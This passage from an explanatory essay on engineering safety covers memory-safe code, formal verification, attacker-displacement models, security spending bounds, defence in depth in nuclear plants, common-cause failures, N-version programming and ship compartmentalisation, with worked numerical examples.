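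The best-known large-scale results come from Google's Android operating system. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). They made up 76 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and, as Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android*, less than 20 per cent in 2025. Because the number of memory-safety flaws also fell, their smaller share is not only the result of an increase in other flaws.

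Google reduced its memory-safety flaws without rewriting most of its old code. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) explains that most of these flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people find and fix the flaws in older code over time. By its estimate, five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer such flaws per line than new code. Writing only new code in a memory-safe language therefore cuts the total quickly.

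Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with a historical figure of around 1,000 for C and C++. One flaw is a very small sample, but even the upper 95 per cent confidence limit, about 5.6 flaws, gives a density of 1.1 per million lines, about 900 times lower than for C and C++. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Rust because testers have had less time to find flaws in Android's newer Rust code, but that could hardly account for most of such a large difference.

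About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer can do things that the language otherwise forbids. This is a common objection to Rust. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety flaws, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep suggests that this is because the marking switches off only some of Rust's checks, programmers keep the unsafe parts small and enclosed, and reviewers look at them more closely. The one flaw was impossible to exploit because Android's memory manager puts guard areas around large blocks of memory, so the error would have caused a crash.

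The move to Rust has not slowed Google's programmers. Rust changes spend about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and programmers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The comparison covers changes of similar size by Google's own developers, many of whom write both languages. Google did not assign the tasks at random, so some of the gap may reflect which projects moved to Rust. A memory-safe language does not prevent most of the remaining 80 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities, such as mistakes in access-control logic.

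Formal verification can deal with some of these too. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code does it. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, a kernel, the core program that controls other programs' access to the machine. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools that later projects could reuse. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of low-level code worked correctly, and it could not show that the specification was what users needed.

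Some independent evidence suggests that verified code has fewer bugs in practice. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) generated random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a verified core, and found errors only in the parts that the proof did not cover. Verification that takes as much work as seL4's makes sense mainly for small components on which everything else depends, which is another reason to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep mechanisms small.

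### When the attacker moves to another target

Attackers may switch to another target when one is hardened. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings but were followed by an increase in other kinds of hostage-taking. Game theorists study this effect with models in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds.

If two undefended targets are worth 10 and 6 to both attacker and defender, and an attack on either is certain to succeed, the attacker strikes the first and the defender loses 10. If the defender hardens the first target until an attack on it succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, the expected loss there is 6, the same as at the second. Hardening only the first target further doesn't reduce the defender's loss, because the attacker can strike the second and still gain 6. To reduce the expected loss below 6, the defender has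 to harden both.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each unit of spending cuts the chance of a successful attack on one target by 0.1. The first four units, all spent on the first target, reduce the loss from 10 to 6. The next four reduce it only from 6 to 4.5, because the defender must now divide them between the two targets. The table shows the expected loss with eight units of spending if a storm is equally likely to strike either target, and if an attacker chooses the target. It assumes that hardening works equally well against storms and attackers.

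| Units on first and second target | Storm | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.5 and 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 and 3 (in proportion to value) | 4.6 | 5.0 |

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reach the same conclusion for a more general problem. The defender should concentrate resources where they have the most effect when the threat is random, but spread them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites when the opponent is strategic. The common practice of dividing a budget in proportion is not optimal in either case.

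In many older models of this kind, known as Blotto games, both sides choose at the same time, and the solutions often require complicated random strategies. Robert Powell's *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* shows that the solution is always simple when the defender moves first. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also allows the defender to spend on border control, intelligence or counter-terrorism, which protect every site at once. In the example above, a measure of this kind that stopped a quarter of all attacks would cut the loss from 6 to 4.5, as much as the second four units of hardening, so it would be the better purchase if it cost less than four units.

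These examples assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) instead models a defender who has only a probability distribution over how much the attacker values each target. The attacker knows these values, sees the defences, and picks the target with the highest product of value and chance of success.

Hardening one target can increase the expected loss by diverting attacks to a more valuable one. Suppose that target A is worth 6 to the defender and target B is worth 10, and that the defender cannot protect B. The attacker's value for each target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With both undefended, each is equally likely to be attacked, and the expected loss is 8. If the defender reduces the chance that an attack on A succeeds to 0.2, the probability of an attack on A falls to 10 per cent, nearly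 all the risk moves to B, and the expected loss rises to 9.1. The loss is lowest when the chance of success at A is about 0.83, but even then it falls only to 7.9. The defender may therefore do better to leave an asset less secure, even if more protection would be free.

In an earlier paper, also called *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) discusses what the model implies for policy. The best plan often leaves less valuable targets undefended. She contrasts this with a US formula that guaranteed every state 0.75 per cent of the money for state terrorism preparedness grants, whatever its risk. Owners who each protect their own asset also tend to spend too much in total, because part of the benefit to each is that the attacker becomes more likely to choose somebody else. Owners can instead spend too little on protection against computer viruses, because keeping one machine clean also protects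 other people's machines.

If a defender has a great many similar targets and cannot tell which the attacker prefers, each one is so unlikely to be attacked that hardening it is not worth the cost. Bier concludes that hardening is worthwhile when the defender can focus on a few attractive targets. Otherwise it may be better to discourage attacks in general, for example through the threat of retaliation.

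The defender in this model prefers to make the defences public, because they can steer the attacker only if he sees them. That fits poorly with the misdirection on Gutfraind's list, which depends on hiding or faking the truth. Bier's result requires an attacker who observes defences accurately and whose preferences do not change in response. She notes that this excludes hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge. In a later paper, also called *Choosing what to protect*, Kjell Hausken objects that the model leaves out the attacker's effort, and he lets the chance of success depend on both sides' resources. The finding that protection shifts attacks does not depend on how effort is modelled, but the exact allocation of defences does.

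### How much to spend

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much an organisation should spend to protect one set of information in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let L be the loss from a breach, multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one. Let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds with no further spending, and S(z) the chance after spending z. The organisation chooses z to minimise

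z + S(z) × L

An organization should keep spending on security until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by only a dollar. Suppose that without any spending, a breach has probability v and would cause a loss of L, and that the expected loss, v × L, is $100,000. If spending z dollars lowers the probability to S(z) = v ÷ (1 + z/25,000), the best choice is to spend $25,000. This halves the expected loss to $50,000, for a total cost of $75,000. If it took $100,000 to halve the probability, with the same form of S(z), the best choice would be to spend nothing.

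Gordon and Loeb proved for two families of functions that the best level of spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. This is an upper limit, not a recommended budget. They also found that an organisation may do better to concentrate its spending on moderately vulnerable information, because the most vulnerable information may be too expensive to protect.

Yuliy Baryshnikov later showed that the bound holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The proof is short. Let h be the share that the last worthwhile dollar removes, and z the total spent. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the remaining loss is at most vL × e^(−hz). The last dollar saves exactly a dollar, so h times the remaining loss equals 1. Multiplying both sides by z gives

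z ≤ vL × hz × e^(−hz)

The expression x × e^(−x) is never larger than 1/e, which it reaches when x is 1, so z cannot exceed vL/e.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound applied to every function that met their basic conditions. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it does not, by constructing a function for which the best spending reaches 50 per cent of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, he could bring that share as close as he liked to 100 per cent.

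Removing a function often works much like Willemson's cases, though they may look contrived. If an old component causes an expected loss of $100,000 and replacing it would cost $90,000 and eliminate that loss, the owner should spend the $90,000. Spending half that amount would not reduce the loss, because a half-finished replacement provides no safety. The 37 per cent ceiling suits measures that an owner can buy a little at a time, such as monitoring or staff training, better than it suits redesign.

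The model also treats the number of attempts as fixed. If attackers move between organisations, spending by one changes the risk to the others, so the right amount for a single firm may be too much or too little for all of them together.

### Removing or repairing code when AI finds the flaws

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In August 2025, automated systems searched widely used open-source programs in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of these, and also found 18 genuine flaws. According to The Next Web, the maintainers of the programming language PHP issued emergency fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with AI models.

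Defenders and attackers can both use such tools, and a simple model with invented numbers shows how this affects the choice between repairing code and removing it. Suppose a component has 20 unknown flaws, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance each year of finding and using each one. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. Repairing half the flaws reduces it to 10 per cent. If AI raises the attackers' chance to 10 per cent per flaw, the annual risk is 88 per cent with all 20 flaws and 65 per cent after half are repaired. The owner would have to repair 18 of the 20 to return to roughly the original risk. Removing the component eliminates all 20, including those nobody has found.

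The same tools might let the owner find and repair all 20 flaws, making the component safer than it had ever been. That is plausible for code that seldom changes and has a well-funded owner. It is harder for code that programmers keep adding to. It is also harder when users are slow to install repairs, because a published repair can show attackers where the flaw was.

Removal works best when the owner doesn't need the function. Given Google's figures on the age of code, replacing old code with new code in the same language may introduce more flaws than it removes, because people have had years to find the flaws in the old code. Writing the replacement in a memory-safe language avoids most of this problem.

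Whether to keep a component then depends on the value of its function. If a successful attack on the hypothetical component would cost $1 million, the expected annual loss rises from $182,000 to $878,000 when attackers get better tools. A component that earns $300,000 a year would no longer be worth keeping unless its owner could reduce the 20 flaws to three or fewer. The fixes would also have to cost less than the component's earnings minus the remaining expected loss.

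## Defence in depth

Owners cannot remove every way into a system and designers cannot allow for every load, so something will eventually get past the first barrier. Defence in depth places several barriers in series, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This helps when people cannot list the hazards in advance, because a later barrier often works whatever went wrong with the earlier ones. For example, a fire door holds back a fire whether it started in a fuse box or a wastepaper basket.

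### Five levels in a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have worked out the idea in most detail. In a typical water-cooled reactor, radioactive material has to get through four physical barriers to reach the public: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the closed circuit that carries the cooling water, and the containment building. Early designers added such barriers one by one, but the barriers themselves need protection. In the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a group of experts who advise the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describe five levels of measures that keep the barriers intact and limit the harm if they fail. A leak in a cooling pipe shows how one level follows another:

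- **Level 1** makes the leak unlikely, through good materials, wide margins, careful maintenance and trained staff.
- **Level 2** comes into play if the pipe leaks anyway. Instruments detect the fault, and control systems or operators bring the plant back to normal.
- **Level 3** deals with a pipe that breaks before anyone can correct the fault. Emergency systems, which engineers designed for this kind of accident, shut the reactor down and keep the core cool.
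- **Level 4** begins if the emergency systems fail too. Staff try to restart them, feed in water from any source they can find, and release pressure through filters to save the containment.
- **Level 5** is for a large escape of radioactive material. Authorities outside the plant measure the contamination, tell people to shelter or leave, and control food.

Early plants had roughly the first three levels. After a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, engineers studied severe accidents more closely and found that a substantial time usually passes between the initiating event and the point at which the core can no longer be saved, which is the time level 4 uses. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 then drew attention to planning outside the plant. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still covers all five levels.

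The IAEA group gives priority to prevention, because a plant becomes harder to predict once it leaves normal conditions. It also says that operators may not keep running a plant with one level of defence missing on the grounds that the others remain, and that designers may not use accident management to excuse a weak design. Independent levels are not feasible for a few failures, such as the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel, so designers have to rely on extra margins, better materials and frequent inspection.

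### Common causes and the beta-factor

Suppose each of two barriers fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely, both barriers fail together 1 time in 10,000. A few thousand tests can establish that a barrier fails about 1 time in 100, but confirming a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a single barrier takes far more. The IAEA group points out that with several independent levels, each part needs only moderate reliability, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience.

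A common-cause failure occurs when one event or flaw disables several barriers at once. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes the barriers to the root cause. If a technician misreads a manual and sets two pressure sensors wrongly, the misreading is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor.

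K. N. Fleming introduced the usual way of calculating the effect, the beta-factor model, in 1975. Let p be the chance that a barrier fails when needed, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause disables every barrier in the group. For n identical barriers,

chance that all fail = [(1 − β) × p]ⁿ + β × p

The first term is the chance that all the barriers fail separately, and the second is the chance that a common cause disables them together. If p is 1 in 100 and a tenth of failures have a common cause, the first term for two barriers is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001. The total is about 1 in 900, or 11 times the figure for independent barriers. The table shows results for other cases with the same p.

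| Share of failures with a common cause | Two barriers | Three barriers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |

A third identical barrier therefore hardly helps when β is 10 per cent, and no number of copies can bring the chance that all of them fail below 1 in 1,000. Reducing β to 1 per cent cuts the original pair's chance of failure to less than a fifth. A designer can reduce β by using different kinds of barrier, for example pairing an electric pump with a steam-driven one. The IAEA group recommends such diversity against errors in design, manufacture and maintenance, and physical separation against fires and floods. Diversity matters even more against an attacker, who can use the same method to open every copy of a lock.

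The weak point of the model is the value of β. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a 37-question checklist for estimating it, which gives values between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary and that an improvement on one or two questions may not change the result. Diversity earns a high score, but some industries avoid it because it complicates maintenance and makes mistakes more likely.

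Records of real failures give a better basis, at least for common equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses US nuclear data from 2006 to 2020. In about 1 per cent of the events where a motor-driven pump failed to start, both pumps of a pair failed. Each of those events counts as two pump failures, so β is about 2 per cent. The share of joint events rose to 3.5 per cent when the cause was environmental, such as heat, vibration or debris. A β of 10 per cent is therefore pessimistic for pumps of this kind.

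Common-cause events in US plants fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. This is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make β harder to estimate.

Nine countries pool their failure records because data are scarce. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 common-cause events in nuclear plants. Every redundant component failed in 173 of them, and at least two but not all failed in 267. The beta-factor model treats all of these as total failures, so it probably understates the value of adding a third or fourth component.

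Human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing faults, caused most of the total failures. In nine events the problem spread from one type of component to another, often through the electrical supply, and using different kinds of pump gives little protection against that. The database also has ten events in digital control equipment from only 59 years of observation, compared with an average of about one event per 100 years for all equipment. The sample is small, but five of the ten events disabled every redundant component.

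### Separately written programs

Copies of a program make poor barriers, because a flaw makes every copy fail on the same inputs. Some designers therefore use N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. If they do, and each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000, two or more should fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 uses two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if they disagree.

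*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this promise. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students at two American universities and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

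The programs were very reliable individually, as six never failed and the worst failed on fewer than 1 input in 100. Knight and Leveson used the 27 failure rates to calculate how many inputs would cause two or more programs to fail if failures were independent. That gives about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

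The students made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot the case of 180 degrees. Students at both universities shared faults, so teaching at one university cannot explain the result.

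Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts. They had tested one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the pair accused them of misstating it. The finding matters most for claims that such a system is extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm independence at the failure rates that life-critical software needs, because the joint failures would be too rare to observe.

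*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the problem asked for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different models and in different languages shared faults, so changing the model or language did not guarantee that two versions would fail differently.

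Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. However, one bad program produced more than half of all the individual failures, and without it the single-program average is about 173. Voting removed nearly all of that program's 10,469 failures, but it could not remove the shared faults, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

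### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to drive the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant was designed for flooded the site. It disabled most of the generators and electrical panels, many of them in basements, and wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away. The cores of all three reactors melted.

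The tsunami weakened several levels of defence at once. Level 1 was already inadequate because the plant's owner and its regulators had accepted too low an estimate of the largest possible tsunami. The flood then cut power to the level 2 instruments and most of the level 3 emergency cooling. At level 4, staff worked in the dark among debris, connected car batteries to read their instruments, and struggled to open vents by hand. At level 5, the earthquake had damaged roads and telephone lines, and officials eventually had to abandon the emergency centre near the plant.

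Some of the generators were of a different type, cooled by air instead of seawater. Two of these, which served reactors 2 and 4, stayed dry, but the panels that distributed their power flooded. A third, at reactor 6, stood on higher ground. Both it and its panels survived, and it kept reactors 5 and 6 cool. Diversity therefore saved a reactor only where the designers had also separated the equipment the generator depended on.

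The IAEA group had written fifteen years earlier that a flood could start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. The beta-factor model tends to hide this danger because it uses one average β for every occasion. In an invented example, two cooling systems are needed once every 10 years and, with a β of 1 per cent, both fail on 1 in 5,050 of those occasions, or about once in 50,000 years. If a flood that disables both comes once in 1,000 years, it causes 98 per cent of the joint failures, and better pumps would prevent almost none of them.

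The lessons in SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) include wider margins against natural hazards, independence between the levels, and avoidance of "cliff edge" effects, where a slightly greater hazard causes a sudden, much greater loss. The IAEA revised its design standard after the accident, and its training material (IAEA, 2024) emphasises independence mainly between levels 3 and 4. Several countries also set up equipment depots and reactor emergency crews.

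Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), of the French electricity company EDF, hold that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth. That is a fair judgement of the principle, since the plant lacked the independence it requires. But the principle did not help the owner notice this beforehand. A list of five levels can look complete even if one flood can reach them all, so somebody has to take each severe hazard in turn and ask what would still work.

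### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson offers the best-known argument for keeping a barrier that appears wasteful in a calculation. It draws on the *Titanic*, which carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its watertight compartments supposedly made it unsinkable. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a ship that really is almost unsinkable. An analyst calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1,000 million for each life they could be expected to save, and that the money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result may be a disaster. He defends safety factors for the same reason.

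A hypothetical example shows how much doubt about a ship's safety analysis would justify carrying lifeboats. Suppose the lifeboats cost $10 million over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the analysis is right that the chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000, they save an expected 0.01 lives, at $1,000 million a life. An owner willing to spend $10 million to save a life should buy them once the chance exceeds 1 in 1,000. The chance would reach that level if 1 in 50 such analyses missed something that sinks 1 ship in 20. People might confidently rule that out for the five-hundredth ship of a proven type, but few could for the first ship of a new type.

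Hansson's argument that barriers are justified because any calculation may be wrong is strongest for a barrier that does not rely on the analysis in doubt. Lifeboats work whether the ship hits ice, catches fire or breaks up for a reason that nobody has thought of, so they are still useful if the analysis of the hull is wrong. A second set of lifeboats would save people if the first set failed, but it shares the weaknesses of the first, such as a crew who cannot launch them in a storm. The argument therefore gives less support to each further copy of the same barrier.

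Swedish engineers apply similar reasoning to nuclear waste. They propose to put it in copper canisters, surround these with clay, and bury them deep in rock. Hansson notes that, by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, not all of these barriers would be necessary. But if the copper fails for some unknown reason, the clay may still hold the waste.

### Objections to more barriers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly coupled, that small failures will sometimes combine in ways nobody can foresee. On this view, an extra safety device can make things worse because it adds parts and connections. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Extra safety devices can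 also cause problems in simple equipment. Two valves in series stop a flow more reliably than one, but they are roughly twice as likely to stop it by mistake.

Lindhout, Kingston-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Unknown Risk*, call the claim that some risks are normal a pitfall for safety managers. They worry that people who accept unknown risks will stop looking for them. This is a reason to keep looking, but it does not show that Perrow was wrong about complexity. Designers can answer his objection better with barriers that are passive or give operators more time. A thick containment wall adds few interactions, and a large volume of cooling water loosens the coupling. Perrow's objection applies mainly to active devices that can start, stop or block something at the wrong moment.

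Another objection is that barriers hide faults. When a spare pump takes over, nobody may notice that the main one has failed, and an emergency pump that nobody uses may be broken for years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standby pump breaks without warning once every 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, it is out of order about 1 per cent of the time. Two such pumps that fail independently and are tested on the same day are both out of order about 1 time in 7,500. This is more often than the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying the two 1 per cent figures, because both pumps are most likely to be broken just before a test. If nobody tests them for ten years, the figure is about 1 in 90.

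Defenders of defence in depth reply that barriers should be tested regularly. The IAEA group requires regular testing and inspection, as well as equipment that staff can test without disturbing the plant. This reply works well for pumps and valves but is weaker for barriers that no one can test under realistic conditions, such as the evacuation of a city.

In a 2004 article on the guarding of nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra barriers can make people less careful, because those who know that someone else is checking may check less themselves. If one inspector misses 10 per cent of faults, two equally careful ones should together miss 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and misses 35 per cent, together they miss 12 per cent, which is more than the first inspector missed alone. Sagan added that managers who feel safer may take greater risks, and that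 hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring one who will help a thief.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found that some organisations avoid much of this. On US aircraft carriers, several people watch each landing and keep talking to each other, and any of them, whatever their rank, can stop it if they see something wrong. Redundancy seems to work there because the crew trains constantly and rewards people who report mistakes.

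The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, however, so its work cannot show how many others could match them. Sagan compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons, and found more near-accidents than the Berkeley view would suggest. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there as a back-up, to report whether the radar base still existed if communications failed. If the crash had cut those communications, the back-up itself could have produced a false sign of attack.

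Nancy Leveson, who ran the software experiment with Knight, later criticised the idea that an accident is a chain of events that one more barrier could break. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines, although no part had broken.

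Leveson also argues that pressure on an organisation can weaken all its barriers at the same time. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the refrigeration unit was off, the gas scrubber was on standby, the flare tower was awaiting repair, and the water sprays could not reach the escaping gas. Cost-cutting and neglect had made this combination likely, but an analyst who treated the four failures as independent would have judged it almost impossible.

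Defenders can answer that the IAEA scheme covers organisations as well as hardware, since the advisory group makes quality assurance and a commitment to safety prerequisites for every level. The failure records still support Leveson's argument, and Chatri and colleagues also trace many common-cause events to a poor safety culture. The remaining dispute is whether a number such as β can represent that kind of cause. The IAEA group concedes that probabilities poorly capture the influence of management, common causes and software. An owner should therefore check that the four existing barriers work before paying for a fifth. At Bhopal, repairing the flare tower would have been a better use of money than designing another device, which the same managers could also have neglected.

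## Compartmentalisation

Compartmentalisation divides a system into parts so that damage to one does not spread to the rest, whereas defence in depth makes a hazard get past several barriers before it does harm. Builders put fire doors in long corridors for this reason, and fuel companies keep large tanks well apart. *Reducing risk through segmentation, permutations, time and space exposure, inverse states* (Todinov, 2015) gives the example of a deep-water pipeline, where the pressure can flatten the pipe at one point and the collapse then runs along it. Thicker steel along the whole length would prevent this at great cost. Engineers instead fit thick steel rings at intervals to stop the collapse, so that the owner has to replace only one stretch.

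The rings work regardless of what dented the pipe. Todinov notes in *Improving Reliability and Reducing Risk by Separation* that methods of this kind do not normally need data on past failures, which makes them useful for new designs. But the designer still has to judge how far the first damage may reach and whether the walls will hold.

### The Titanic's bulkheads

Fifteen steel walls, called bulkheads, ran across the *Titanic* and divided the hull into 16 compartments. The builders spaced them so that the ship would float with any two compartments flooded. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in its *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect* (1912), found that the ship would have stayed afloat even with the four forward compartments flooded.

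The iceberg opened six of the Titanic's watertight compartments. The leak in the sixth was no bigger than the flow from a deck hose and made little difference. In the first five, water stood about 14 feet above the keel within ten minutes, and the pumps could not have kept up.

Most of the *Titanic*'s forward bulkheads went up only to E deck, about 11 feet above the waterline amidships. The weight of water in five compartments pulled the bow down until the sea ran over the top of the bulkhead behind the fifth. The next boiler room filled, the bow sank further, and the water went over the next bulkhead. The compartments were therefore separate only while the ship stayed nearly level. The ship would have floated with four compartments flooded but was certain to sink with five. Nuclear engineers now look for this kind of abrupt change, which they call a cliff edge.

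The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry also considered other designs. A watertight deck over the bulkheads would have kept the ship afloat, as would extending the bulkhead behind the sixth compartment up to C deck. Lengthwise walls would have left the ship afloat but leaning, which the crew could have corrected with ballast water. Most of these conclusions assume that the ice did not seriously damage the seventh compartment, No. 4 boiler room, but the evidence on this was doubtful. Chirnside's *Would Higher Watertight Bulkheads Have Saved Titanic?* recounts testimony by Edward Wilding, a naval architect for the builders, that no height of bulkhead would have been enough if that compartment had been seriously damaged. Like the Port Authority after Sandy, the builders then prepared for the accident that had just happened, altering the sister ship *Olympic* so that it could in theory float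 with its first six compartments flooded.

According to the inquiry, the ship would probably have floated somewhat longer if the crew had left the watertight doors open, because water would have run towards the stern and the bow would have stayed up for a time. Bulkheads keep water out of the rest of the ship but concentrate the water's weight in one place, which can be worse when the damage is too large for them to contain the flooding.

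### Testing damage stability by probability

Nobody can forecast where another ship will strike a hull or how large the hole will be. The rules in the international convention on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, deal with this by averaging over the possible holes. According to *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability Regulations*, the designer takes each compartment and each group of neighbouring compartments and calculates two numbers. One, p, is the chance that a collision floods exactly that group, estimated from records of past damage. The other, s, is the chance that the ship then survives. Adding up the products gives the "attained index":

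A = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The chance that a hole floods exactly two neighbouring compartments is the chance that it lies within their joint length, minus the chance that it lies wholly within one of them. The designer repeats the calculation for three loading conditions, from light to deeply laden, and takes a weighted average.

A must be at least a required index, R, which rises with the number of people on board. The formula in the British *Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on Damage Stability* (2023) gives 0.72 for a passenger ship with fewer than 400 people, 0.86 for one with 2,200, roughly the number on the *Titanic*, and 0.90 for one with 6,000.

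In an invented example, 60 per cent of collisions would flood one compartment of a ship, 30 per cent would flood two, and 10 per cent would flood three or more. If the ship survives every one-compartment flood, 70 per cent of two-compartment floods and no larger floods, its index is 0.60 + (0.70 × 0.30) = 0.81. That is high enough for the ship to carry 300 people but not 2,200. To carry 2,200, it would have to survive nearly 90 per cent of two-compartment floods.

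The index measures the chance of survival once a collision has happened, so the designer does not need to know how often ships collide. It does depend on how large the holes usually are, which the drafters concede they cannot determine accurately from the available statistics. They therefore call the index a comparative measure of how well designers have divided their ships. Regulators had to choose R by other means. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (2015), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, suggested a level after comparing costs and benefits for five sample ships, and SOLAS substantially raised R for passenger ships built from 2020. European governments still worried about smaller car ferries, and the formula the European Union agreed on in 2023 raises R from 0.72 to 0.78 for a ferry with 400 people on board.

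A ship might also reach its required index and still have one place where a small hole would sink it, because the index is an average. The drafters therefore added a separate "minor damage" test for passenger ships. They also kept special rules for the bow and the bottom, because collision records do not describe ramming and grounding damage well.

### How many compartments to build

A simple model with invented numbers shows how an owner could choose the number of compartments. A warehouse holds goods worth V, and q is the probability of a fire, the initiating event, during the building's life. Fire walls divide the warehouse into n equal compartments at a cost of k each, and a fire destroys only the compartment in which it starts. The expected total cost is

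qV/n + kn

Each additional compartment reduces the loss by less than the one before but costs the same. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, which is where the slope, −qV/n² + k, equals zero. This gives

n = √(qV/k)

If the goods are worth $100 million and the chance of a fire is 5 per cent, qV is $5 million. If each compartment costs $50,000 (k), the best number of compartments (n) is √($5 million/$50,000), or 10. The expected loss is then $0.5 million and the walls cost another $0.5 million. The total is $1 million, compared with just over $5 million without any division.

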